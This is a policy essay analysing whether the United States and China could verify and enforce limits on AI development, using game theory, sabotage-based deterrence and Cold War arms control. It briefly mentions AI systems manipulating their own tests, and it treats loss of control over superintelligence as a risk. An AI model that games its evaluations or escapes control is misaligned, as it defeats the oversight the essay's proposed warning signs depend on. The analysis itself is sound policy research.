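In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) propose using this pressure to get an agreement. They argue that China will not accept a deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently second. In their view, the United States should therefore be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress, and use the threat to obtain limits on both countries. In an earlier commentary, republished by the Institute for Law & AI, they called international collaboration the rational American response to China's advances.

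Whether a deal keeps China in second place depends on the kind of limit the two countries choose. Suppose the United States is a year ahead. If both countries agree to a speed limit and advance at the same rate, China stays behind for as long as the deal lasts. If they agree on a ceiling instead, China can reach it a year or so after the United States, and then they are equal. A ceiling on capability therefore fits China's interests better than the speed limit Amodei discusses, though it would require the United States to give up its lead.

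Throttling could make the ceiling attractive to China. Without a deal, China would face tighter controls and might fall further behind, while a deal could give it more chips, under monitoring, and eventual parity with the United States below the ceiling. To agree, the United States would have to judge that China's restraint was worth more than staying ahead.

The offer is likely to lose value as Chinese chipmaking improves. Rhodium Group projects that if China's factories expand quickly, the advantage from strict controls would fall from 12 times in 2027 to 5 times in 2030. In that case, Washington would do better to negotiate soon. But some American officials may prefer to use the controls to protect their lead. Amodei's rule about slowing down by no more than the American lead gives them another reason to hold China back without offering Beijing anything.

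### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

A harsher way to hold a rival back is sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* and Arnold criticised. They argue that a state trying to dominate the world through AI endangers every other state, whether it succeeds or loses control of its system. They expect the other states to threaten to sabotage the project, and each government to hold back because of that threat.

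Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that is supposed to prevent nuclear war. The possible attacks range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They think the major AI powers are already in this situation because large AI projects are relatively easy to disrupt. To keep it stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside them.

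MIRI, a research institute that favours stopping the development of superintelligence, drew up seven conditions that a deterrent threat has to meet:

1. The rival cannot take the unwanted action without crossing a red line.
2. Other states can see when it does.
3. They can tell it clearly where the line is.
4. It believes that they are able to carry out the threat.
5. It believes that they are willing to.
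6. The threatened cost is greater than the gain.
7. Its leaders take costs and benefits into account.

MIRI doubts that MAIM meets most of them. Hendrycks's example of a red line is thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. MIRI replies that this is about the last point at which anyone could react, and that a permitted project, such as automated coding, might very quickly become a forbidden one. A country could also advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Rhodium Group's description of recursive self-improvement as a spectrum illustrates the same problem. Laboratories have used AI in their work for years, and there is no clear point at which that use becomes unacceptable.

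Arnold's question about observing AI progress also applies here, since a foreign government might not be able to see the line being crossed. MIRI adds that the proposal is partly circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections, but the threat depends on noticing a violation, which may be impossible without inspections.

Wildeford and Delaney compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, its source is usually clear, and retaliation is almost certain to do terrible damage, but none of this is true of a dispute over AI. They warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's communications and coding style, so a government might not know who had attacked it.

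A state upholding an agreement usually needs the violator to know who responded and why, or the response won't discourage the next violation, whereas a state trying to win may be happy for its rival to blame an accident or a third country. Covert sabotage can also look like cheating. If a laboratory in a compliant country failed without explanation, its government might suspect its treaty partner and start preparing to leave the treaty.

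Sabotage also tends to delay projects without ending them. MIRI points out that developers whose training run goes wrong can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them.

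Suppose sabotage makes each project lose one month in four. A project that needed 12 months now takes 16, and a rival that needed 15 takes 20, so the leader still finishes first. A delay could be decisive if one state used it to overtake its rival, or if the two governments were about to agree on a limit. Otherwise, sabotage only prolongs the race.

MIRI doubts that a state could deter a rival that expects to gain world dominance or permanent security by threatening only to delay it. To deter it, the state would have to threaten wider attacks, including on targets unrelated to AI, which would increase the danger of war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might decide that even American dominance through AI is a smaller risk than nuclear war, and Washington might guess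 this and ignore their threats.

A defender of the proposal replied to Wildeford and Delaney that states can develop their red lines over time and explain them to each other. Like Hendrycks and Khoja, the defender expected fully automated research to take long enough for rivals to act. The defender added that rivals would have a strong reason to act, because a small lead in time could become a large lead in capability during those months. These replies are fair, but they mostly concern how states might improve the arrangement, and they don't resolve MIRI's doubt about whether sabotage can do more than delay a project.

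MIRI suggests drawing the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Other states could then see a violation more easily and would have more time to respond, but this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

Keeping MAIM working would itself take a fair amount of cooperation, since states would have to discuss red lines, share information and leave their data centres open to attack. A state that wanted to win would do the reverse. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of protecting data centres, hiding progress and threatening massive retaliation for any attack. This would keep the option of a decisive victory but take away China's means of enforcing a limit on the United States. The shared-capabilities argument is therefore weaker here than for verification, because capabilities that help one state enforce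 limits on its rival can leave the rival unable to enforce any in return.

Military strikes have the same problem in a more extreme form. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, wrote in 2023 that the parties to a moratorium should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre in a country that had not joined. The United States and China together could make that threat to almost any other country, but neither could make it to the other without risking nuclear war.

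### Why threats need assurance

The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat has to include a promise. A gunman who says he will shoot if you take another step must also convince you that he won't shoot if you stand still. If you expect him to shoot either way, you have no reason to stop. In arms control, assurance is a credible promise not to punish a state that complies.

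The inequality at the start of the section left this out. If *q* is the chance that a state suffers the punishment even though it complies, it will comply only if

(*p* − *q*)*C* > *G*

The same invented numbers, with *G* at 4 and *C* at 10, illustrate this. A fairly weak enforcer might punish half of all violations and only 5% of compliant states. The left-hand side is 4.5, so compliance is worthwhile. A dominant enforcer might punish 95% of violations but also attack or exploit 60% of compliant states. The left-hand side falls to 3.5, and the target does better by cheating.

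A power strong enough to enforce a deal may also be strong enough to ignore it. If the United States could shut down any data centre in China, Chinese leaders would have to wonder what would stop it from doing so after they gave up their best AI projects. An American president could sincerely promise not to, but a successor could break the promise. Libya and Iran are the cases leaders are most likely to remember. Such doubts matter less to a race winner that can use force whatever its rival chooses. But a government that expects to be crushed after surrendering has a strong reason to keep a secret project, so even a winner would find containment easier if it could reassure its rival.

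The United States would find it hard to give this assurance about chips. It has announced, abandoned, loosened and tightened its controls within two years. It would also still have reasons to restrict chips under any AI agreement, since Chinese companies compete with American ones and Chinese armed forces could use the technology. Because Washington might want to withhold chips anyway, its threat to do so is credible, but its promise to supply them is less so.

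Drexler's *Coercive Cooperation*, published on AI Prospects, borrows Schelling's distinction between a threat and a warning. A state that makes a threat commits itself to something costly that it might later prefer not to do, while a state that gives a warning tells its rival what it would do in its own interest. Drexler thinks warnings about the dangers of an uncontrolled race may be more credible and less provocative than threats, and he wants states to use pressure to reach an arrangement that benefits both. But Schelling also requires that the rival have a reason to expect better treatment if it agrees, and a warning alone doesn't provide one.

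One way to provide this is to exchange concessions in small steps. The United States could release a limited number of chips each quarter in return for inspections during that quarter, so that neither side would lose much if the other broke its word. American leverage would weaken as China accumulated chips. This is partly intentional, because China would become less vulnerable to a sudden cut-off. MIRI also suggests combining threats with credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

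A treaty could instead leave each side able to hurt the other. China could keep its nuclear deterrent and some power to restrict trade, while the United States kept its influence over chips. That would give each government a reason to comply and some protection if it complied. It would also rule out the one-sided dominance that Aschenbrenner wants, so a state can't assume that every increase in its power brings an enforceable agreement closer.

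### Whether an agreement needs much enforcement

Katzke and Futerman think cooperation needs little enforcement. They argue that the race endangers even the winner. If both governments accept this, neither wants to cheat while the other is holding back. *G* is then negative, and the inequality holds even without a threat. Each government mainly needs evidence that the other has stopped.

The illustrative payoffs in Drexler's essay support the same conclusion. Cooperation is worth 95 to each side, winning is worth 100, and losing is worth −100. If abandoning cooperation led to a contest that one side had to win, a state would need to be more than 97.5% sure of victory to justify it. The figures are arbitrary, but they show why a state that thinks it might lose has little to gain from restarting the race.

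In that case, resuming the race might be the only punishment an agreement needed. Each government would know that if it cheated and the other noticed, both would be back in a race that neither wanted. This would also reduce the assurance problem, because neither state would need enough power to coerce the other.

A government's calculation changes if it becomes confident that it can control superintelligence and finish before anyone notices. Wagman assumes instead that each side will suspect the other of continuing in secret. She proposes that they agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI systems taking over more of the research or trying to manipulate their tests, and on which work must slow or pause when these appear. Such an agreement would make it harder for a government to claim that its own project was the safe exception, but it would still need a penalty that worked on a government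 that made the claim anyway.

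## Whether states that could agree would choose to

Two governments could have every capability an agreement needs and still choose to race. Whether Katzke and Futerman's confidence or Wagman's suspicion is justified depends largely on what a state would gain by racing alone. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on others' choices, can show how much that gain matters.

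### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), advocates of racing see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. If neither races, each gets a payoff of 3. A state that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. If both race, each gets 2.

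If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so knowing what China is doing doesn't change the United States' choice. China can reason the same way, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. An agreement would need a penalty large enough to make cheating unattractive.

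In a trust dilemma, each side likes mutual restraint best but will race if it expects the other to race. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence has this form because its dangers threaten the winner as well. Here are their illustrative payoffs, with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

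Katzke and Futerman's table gives the payoffs as "2,0" when the row player holds back and the column player races. This fits their text only if the column player's payoff comes first. If the row player's payoff came first, as is usual, a state would do better to hold back even against a racing rival, which contradicts the text.

Suppose American leaders think China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification "could be far from perfect" and still allow cooperation.

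The 11% depends heavily on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back. The payoff for holding back alone matters even more. Katzke and Futerman describe being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case for a state, yet in their table it is only slightly worse than a race. If it were worth −100 and the other payoffs stayed the same, the required confidence would rise to 93%. They could reply that a race might end in war or loss of control and so be nearly as bad. If a mutual race were worth −90, the required confidence would fall from 93% to 56%.

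They give another example of how fear of a rival can drive a race. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider the two outcomes equally bad, they will build one. If evidence lowered the second estimate below 10%, they would decide not to build, even though some doubt remained.

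In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon doubts that two states would stay in a trust dilemma for long, because they could resolve it by talking. If he is right, the lack of an AI agreement suggests that something else is preventing one. American and Chinese leaders may not see the dangers as Katzke and Futerman do, or they may expect to gain by cheating. Katzke and Futerman regard political will as a bigger obstacle than the technical means of verification.

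Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to show that racing is a bad choice by revising the prisoner's dilemma. They lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then worth no more than mutual restraint. But if its rival races, a state gets 1 by racing too and 0 by holding back, so racing is the better choice if there is any doubt about the rival. They add that cooperation would bring further benefits, such as joint safety research. If these raised the value of mutual restraint to 4, holding back would be the better choice for a state that was more than 50% confident its rival would do the same.

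They also point out that a state's choice affects what its rival will do. If the United States races, China may conclude that restraint is hopeless and start racing too. In July 2025 they thought the two countries were not yet in a race to AGI, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems and researchers still moved between countries. That view is harder to defend now that the American government officially intends to win, but each state's choice still depends on what it expects the other to do.

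### When cheating tempts

Suppose that a state would gain more by cheating undetected than by complying. Let *R* be the value of complying while the other side complies, *T* the value of cheating undetected, and *P* the value of cheating when the other side catches it in time. If *d* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth *dP* + (1 − *d*)*T*. A state will therefore comply only if

*d* > (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

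If *R* is 6, *P* is 1 and undetected cheating is worth 10, the other side has to detect more than 44% of attempts. If undetected cheating is worth 100, because it would bring a decisive military advantage, the other side has to detect 95%. Verification therefore has to be better when a state could gain more by cheating. Someone who thinks that superintelligence would let its owner dominate the world has good reason to doubt that a moderately reliable inspection system would be enough.

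A state that cheats might also lose control of what it builds. If the chance of this is *q* and losing control is worth −100, then undetected cheating is worth 100(1 − *q*) − 100*q*, or 100 − 200*q*.

| Chance of losing control | Value of undetected cheating | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 95% |
| 20% | 60 | 92% |
| 40% | 20 | 74% |
| 50% | 0 | None |

A one-in-five chance of catastrophe barely changes how much verification a treaty needs. Cheating stops being worth more than complying only when the chance reaches 47%. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma describes states above that level, and Wagman's suspicion makes more sense below it.

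These figures may exaggerate the problem, because they assume that a state caught cheating still gets 1. If discovery restarted a race that both states expected to be disastrous, *P* might be −20. With a 20% chance of losing control, the required detection rate would then fall from 92% to 68%. Stronger enforcement would also lower the required rate. With no danger of losing control, it would fall from 95% to 63% if the other side could impose a loss of 50 on a state caught cheating.

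A third way to make cheating less attractive is to reduce what a successful cheater gains. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advanced AI, whichever country develops it first, including by developing ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. The paper presents this strategy as an alternative to racing and to restricting AI, but it could also support a treaty. If American defences reduced the value of successful Chinese cheating from 100 to 10, inspectors would need to catch 44% of attempts instead of 95%.

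### How dangerous the race has to look

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show that the same race can be either kind of game. In their model, each of two countries develops AGI at a normal or accelerated pace. Accelerating makes a country more likely to finish first, but if either country does it, both suffer some expected harm.

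Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 and finishing second 20. Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50% chance of finishing first, while a country that accelerates alone has a 70% chance. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 16, which is 20% of the difference between 100 and 20. If the shared harm is less than 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more, they can settle into either mutual caution or a mutual race. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation would require verification even in the second case, because each country would still accelerate if it expected the other to. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding risks such as misuse and proliferation to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

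*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) considers a race in which one country is ahead. Each country can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its system as safe as possible. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers. The paper then examines how bad a catastrophe has to be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before a country prefers to pause.

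The table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and the leader's advantage is fairly reliable. A cost of 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good.

| Cost of catastrophe above which | Evenly matched | Leader 90% likely to win |
|---|---|---|
| The leader pauses if the other country pauses | 1.6 | Any cost |
| The other country pauses if the leader pauses | 1.6 | 3.7 |
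| The leader pauses even if the other country races | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| The other country pauses even if the leader races | 8.9 | 16.8 |

If the countries are evenly matched, both race when the cost is below 1.6, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9, both pause even without trust, an outcome labeled Safe Harmony.

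When the cost is between 1.0 and 3.7, a strong leader pauses but its rival races, because the pause gives the rival a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome Subversion. The leader needs to verify what its rival is doing even though it does not want to race itself.

For evenly matched countries, the threshold would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8 if the loser of a safe race still got 30% of the winner's benefit, or if the outcome of the race were twice as uncertain. A government that wants a pause therefore has reason to reassure its rival that losing the race would be bearable.

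If a catastrophe could mean human extinction, many people would consider it far more than 1.6 times as bad as victory would be good. The countries in the model would then be willing to pause. But governments act on what their leaders believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders are coming to see loss of control as more costly, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. Much of this evidence is about researchers and voters rather than leaders. In September 2026, Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests that researchers' and voters' concern has not yet changed how the White House weighs the risks.

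The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues note that American parties compete in a presidential election every four years, which can reward policies that are bad for the country in the long run. A president might reject a useful treaty because opponents could portray it as surrender, or sign a weak one because it would be popular.

### Whether equals find it easier to stop

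Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025). The winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. Running makes sense if you start half a mile from the finish and your opponent has the full ten miles to run, but canceling the race makes more sense if you both start at the beginning. They conclude that if DeepSeek had really caught up with American companies, the United States should have become more interested in cooperation.

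One objection is that a bigger lead in AI might bring a much bigger reward, because better AI speeds up the next advance. If so, a leader would be justified in racing harder. But when two countries are nearly level, extra investment gains either one little, and the other can match it.

Roussel and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, since the leader in their model is more willing to pause and evenly matched countries are more tempted to race. The main reason for the difference is that a pause in their model preserves the leader's lead, while Goldstein and Salib's truce cancels the race. If both countries pause, a leader with a 90% chance of winning still has a 90% chance, and its victory will be safer. If they agree to a truce, the leader gives up a prize that it had almost won.

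A country that is well ahead should therefore accept a temporary pause more readily than a permanent limit. Amodei's rule that democracies acting alone can slow down only by as much as their lead follows the same logic. Evenly matched countries have more reason to cancel the race, because each could easily lose. But each could also win with a short secret sprint, so they need better verification than the footrace analogy suggests.

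### Why repetition may not help

Rivals often cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again. A state that cheats on a trade deal this year may lose next year's trade. If future dealings are valuable enough, the threat of losing them can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma.

AGI could end those future dealings. Abraham and colleagues therefore model a race with many rounds, where AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. Both countries stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Until AGI arrives, each round brings some benefit from ordinary AI progress.

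Suppose each country gets 3 per round if both are cautious and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone gets 4. The gain from accelerating alone when AGI arrives is still 16, and the shared harm is 6. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in each round, cooperating is worth about 22 more than cheating, because the countries can expect many more rounds. If the chance is 50%, cheating is worth 2 more than cooperating.

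An agreement that works while AGI seems distant may fail as AGI gets closer, even if nobody's preferences have changed. If Amodei is right that world-transforming AI could be a year or two away, the United States and China can expect few chances to punish each other for violations. They would have to rely more on stopping violations before they succeed.

Fearon describes a harsher case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. However valuable their future dealings would be, the threat of retaliation can't deter an ambush, because the victim of a successful one is dead. If superintelligence could permanently disarm a rival, the United States and China would be in much the same position. If it would only bring faster economic growth, the loser could still retaliate, and repeated dealings would help more.

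### Capabilities that come late or to one side

The shared-capabilities argument fails if only superintelligence can provide the capabilities it relies on, because by then it would be too late for a treaty. The argument is also weaker if only one side has those capabilities.

Some proposed ways of making an agreement trustworthy depend on very advanced AI. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* considers what happens to earlier promises once a state has a decisive advantage, and suggests two remedies. A much better lie detector could show whether leaders intend to keep their word, and a superintelligence could refuse to help its own country disempower others. The refusal could help only once a superintelligence exists, and by then its owner may no longer need anyone's agreement. A lie detector might come earlier, but the other side would have to trust it.

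The shared-capabilities argument is more reliable for capabilities that states already have or could develop with less advanced AI, such as inspectors, power meters and secure software.

Verification might also improve too slowly to keep up with AI. Suppose inspectors can detect 40% of violations this year and 80% next year, while the value of successful cheating rises from 10 to 100 as superintelligence gets closer. With the payoffs used earlier, the detection rate the treaty requires rises from 44% to 95%. The actual detection rate would double, but the shortfall would grow from 4 percentage points to 15.

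An agreement can also fail if one side is much better at detecting violations. Suppose the United States could detect 95% of Chinese violations, while China could detect only 30% of American ones. If undetected cheating is worth 10, China has no reason to cheat, but the United States would get an average of 7.3 by cheating and only 6 by complying. China can work this out, so it should refuse to sign. To get an agreement, the United States would have to let China see enough to detect more than 44% of American violations.

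The United States might prefer to use its advantage to win. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing −100 and an agreement 6. A state that expects the race to end in either a win or a loss should then race if its chance of winning is more than 53%. Drexler's payoffs, in which cooperation is worth 95, require a chance of more than 97.5%. The difference comes almost entirely from the value of the agreement. Even a confident leader has little reason to gamble if an agreement would allow most of the medical and economic benefits of AI, but racing looks much better if an agreement would mean giving up those benefits for decades.

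A state with all three capabilities and a large lead is therefore the most able to win and perhaps the least willing to agree. The best time for an agreement may be before either side knows it has such an advantage, provided verification tools are ready by then.

### Why a future winner's promises are hard to believe

Fearon's work on shifting power explains why a rival may fight now even though the leader might offer to treat it well after winning. Suppose that victory is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. Each side has a 50% chance of winning today, but the leader's chance will rise to 90% once its AI is ready.

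If the rival acts now, its even chance of victory is worth 50 and it loses 10 by fighting, so it can expect 40. If it waits, the leader will be able to expect 80 from fighting, which is 90 less the 10 it would lose, so the leader will concede no more than 20 in any deal. The rival therefore does better by acting now, whether by military attack or some other attempt to stop the project.

Both sides would rather split the 100 equally than fight. But the leader cannot bind itself to that split, because nobody can make it keep its promise once its odds reach 90% and it can demand at least 80. In Fearon's fuller model, the states bargain over many periods, and even if the rising state offers its rival everything in the first period, that may not make up for what the rival will lose later.

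This can happen even if each state knows everything about the other's strength and intentions. Better intelligence therefore doesn't solve the problem, and it may show the rival more clearly that it has little time left to act. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps instead thinks the greatest danger lies in a long period before AGI when states are uncertain about each other's progress, so a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. She may be right about wars that begin with a mistake, but the rival in Fearon's example makes no mistake, and faster progress would bring the shift in power sooner.

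Fearon uses Germany in 1914 to illustrate the danger. German leaders were willing to risk a European war partly because they expected Russia to keep getting stronger. Russia might have wanted to promise not to use its new strength to press Austria-Hungary in the Balkans, but everyone could see that it could break the promise once it was stronger. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to take the risk, though he does not think it caused the war by itself.

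A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by limiting its own future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) gives the examples of states creating demilitarised zones or abandoning weapons programmes. An AI treaty could limit the leader in a similar way. If a verified limit kept the leader's odds at 60%, the leader could get 50 by fighting, so it might concede as much as 50 in a deal. The rival could then get more by waiting than the 40 it would get by acting now. A limit on AI development is easier to believe than a promise to share the benefits after winning, because the other side can check it while both states are still strong.

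Goldstein and Salib propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory so that both countries would receive the most powerful systems at the same time and neither would gain a sudden advantage. Each country would still have to check for secret projects, as it would under the international collaboration that Adler suggested.

Fearon's argument also applies to concessions that make a rival stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more. Powell (2006) finds that the same basic mechanism causes this kind of conflict and wars that states start because a rival is rising. Advanced chips resemble strategic territory in this respect. If the United States sold China many chips in return for a treaty, China could use them to bargain for better terms or to race. This is another reason to deliver chips in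 small steps.

Nuclear weapons may make the problem less severe than the example suggests. Fearon doubts that AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power. In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A country with much better technology can lose such an auction if its opponent cares more about the outcome. The leading country's bargaining power might therefore never approach that of a state with a 90% chance of victory.

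Each side would also lose far more than 10 in a nuclear conflict. If each lost 40, the rival could expect only 10 by acting now. A later deal might give it as much as 50, even if the leader's odds of winning had risen to 90%, although the leader could offer much less. The rival would therefore have a stronger reason to wait.

Leaders may not believe any of this. In another chapter, Karl Mueller argues that the decision to attack depends on what leaders expect AI to do, whether or not they are right. If China's leaders became convinced that an American system was about to disarm them, they might attack even if Fearon's doubts about the technology were correct. They might instead expect to copy AGI soon after the Americans built it, and Mueller suggests that China could be content to do that and benefit from American work. If China expected to catch up, it would have less reason to attack,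 but also less reason to accept inspections and limits in order to stop the race.

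## Cold War arms control as a test

The United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons for more than four decades and negotiated for much of that time, so their history is one way to test the shared-capabilities argument. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) compares the AI race to the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s and calls for a new détente based on AI arms control.

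### What would count as evidence

If the argument is right, Cold War rivals should have reached working agreements where they could verify compliance, had good intelligence about each other and could enforce the terms. They should have failed where any of these was missing, either by never signing an agreement or by breaking one.

| | A working agreement | No working agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **All three capabilities present** | Supports the argument | Suggests that at least one side was unwilling |
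| **At least one missing** | Counts against the argument | Supports the argument |

If two capable governments refuse to sign a treaty, the argument is less useful, but their refusal doesn't disprove it. Stronger evidence against it would be a case where one state made its rival stop even though nobody could have checked or enforced a treaty. A capability that brought one state closer to victory while making agreement harder would also count against it.

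The evidence about capabilities has to come from before the deal. A historian who infers from the two governments' signing that verification was good enough is assuming the link between capability and agreement that the test is meant to check.

A handful of cases can't settle whether the argument is right. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. If the argument were wrong and half of these fitted it by chance, six picked at random would all fit only one time in 64, but an author free to choose would have more than a hundred fitting cases to pick from. Failures are also harder to find than treaties, because governments that saw no hope of agreement often never opened talks.

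Coe and Vaynman chose cases to differ in period, weapon and country. The arms races they cover account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, so they are larger than typical races. The introduction to the collection by Kreps and colleagues adds that nuclear technology had visible infrastructure and few other uses, unlike AI. The success of arms control for missile silos is therefore weak evidence that it would work for data centres, and its failure for laboratories may be more relevant.

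### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945–49

From the summer of 1945 until August 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In April 1947 the head of the new Atomic Energy Commission told President Truman that none of the weapons was ready for use.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect every country. No country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed instead that states ban and destroy nuclear weapons first and settle the controls afterwards.

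Either order would have left one side exposed. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and abandon its own project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm with no way to check on Soviet laboratories. A United Nations commission endorsed the American plan that December, but the Soviet Union abstained and could block it in the Security Council, so the plan was never adopted.

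American intelligence could detect a Soviet nuclear test within days but had badly misjudged Soviet progress towards a bomb. On 20 September 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953. It had already tested one on 29 August, and on 3 September an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion. The Soviet Union knew far more about the American project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed on detailed designs, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki.

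The United States also doubted that it could make the Soviet Union stop. In May 1949 a Pentagon committee studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It concluded that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% but would not by itself bring surrender, and the large Soviet army could still have advanced into western Europe.

Despite its four-year lead, the United States therefore could neither stop its rival nor reach a deal, and it lacked much the same things for each. This is consistent with the pessimistic half of the argument, but there are other possible explanations. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and might have refused any plan, however good the inspections. Truman never seriously tried to use the monopoly to force the Soviet Union to stop, though some Americans urged him to, so nobody knows what a determined attempt would have achieved.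 An advocate of racing could also argue that a few dozen hand-built bombs are a poor guide to superintelligence, which might increase the leader's power much faster.

### The test ban

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in 1958. An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris, which other countries can collect without anyone's permission. An underground explosion may leave only seismic waves, and in the early 1960s seismologists could not always tell these from the waves of a small earthquake. To settle doubtful cases, inspectors would have to visit the site, where they might also spy.

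Daley writes that by early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the treaty's wording. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had told the Soviets a few inspections would be enough, but the Americans denied having said so.

Both numbers were political judgements, not seismological ones, about how much doubt a government should accept, as Daley points out. Some invented figures show how little the number of inspections could settle on its own. Suppose seismographs record 50 unexplained tremors in a year and one of them is a secret test. Inspectors who visit three sites at random have a 6% chance of finding it, and visiting seven raises that to 14%. If better seismographs narrow the suspects to ten, the chances rise to 30% and 70%, so three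 inspections with the better seismographs would be more likely to find the test than seven without them.

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect on its own. They left out underground tests, which would have required on-site inspections to verify. This is good evidence that verification shaped the agreement. But the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their testing underground and carried out more than a thousand further explosions.

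Seismology improved quickly, partly because the dispute had persuaded the American government to pay for it. The United States helped set up a worldwide network of standard seismographs, and researchers learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing waves that travel through the Earth's interior with waves that travel along its surface. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault. When their interior waves are equally strong, an explosion usually produces weaker surface waves than an earthquake.

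In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The Reagan administration later charged that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit. Many seismologists thought the charge rested partly on a mistaken comparison. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so a permitted Soviet test could look too large to an analyst who estimated its size as if it had taken place in Nevada.

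The two governments worked on the problem together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Each exploded a bomb at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in what is now Kazakhstan in September, while the other's scientists measured the explosion there. In one American method, the shock wave crushed a cable in a hole near the bomb, and the rate of crushing showed the size of the explosion. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) credits the experiment with helping later arms control agreements. In 1990 the governments agreed on new verification rules for the 1974 treaty and brought it into force.

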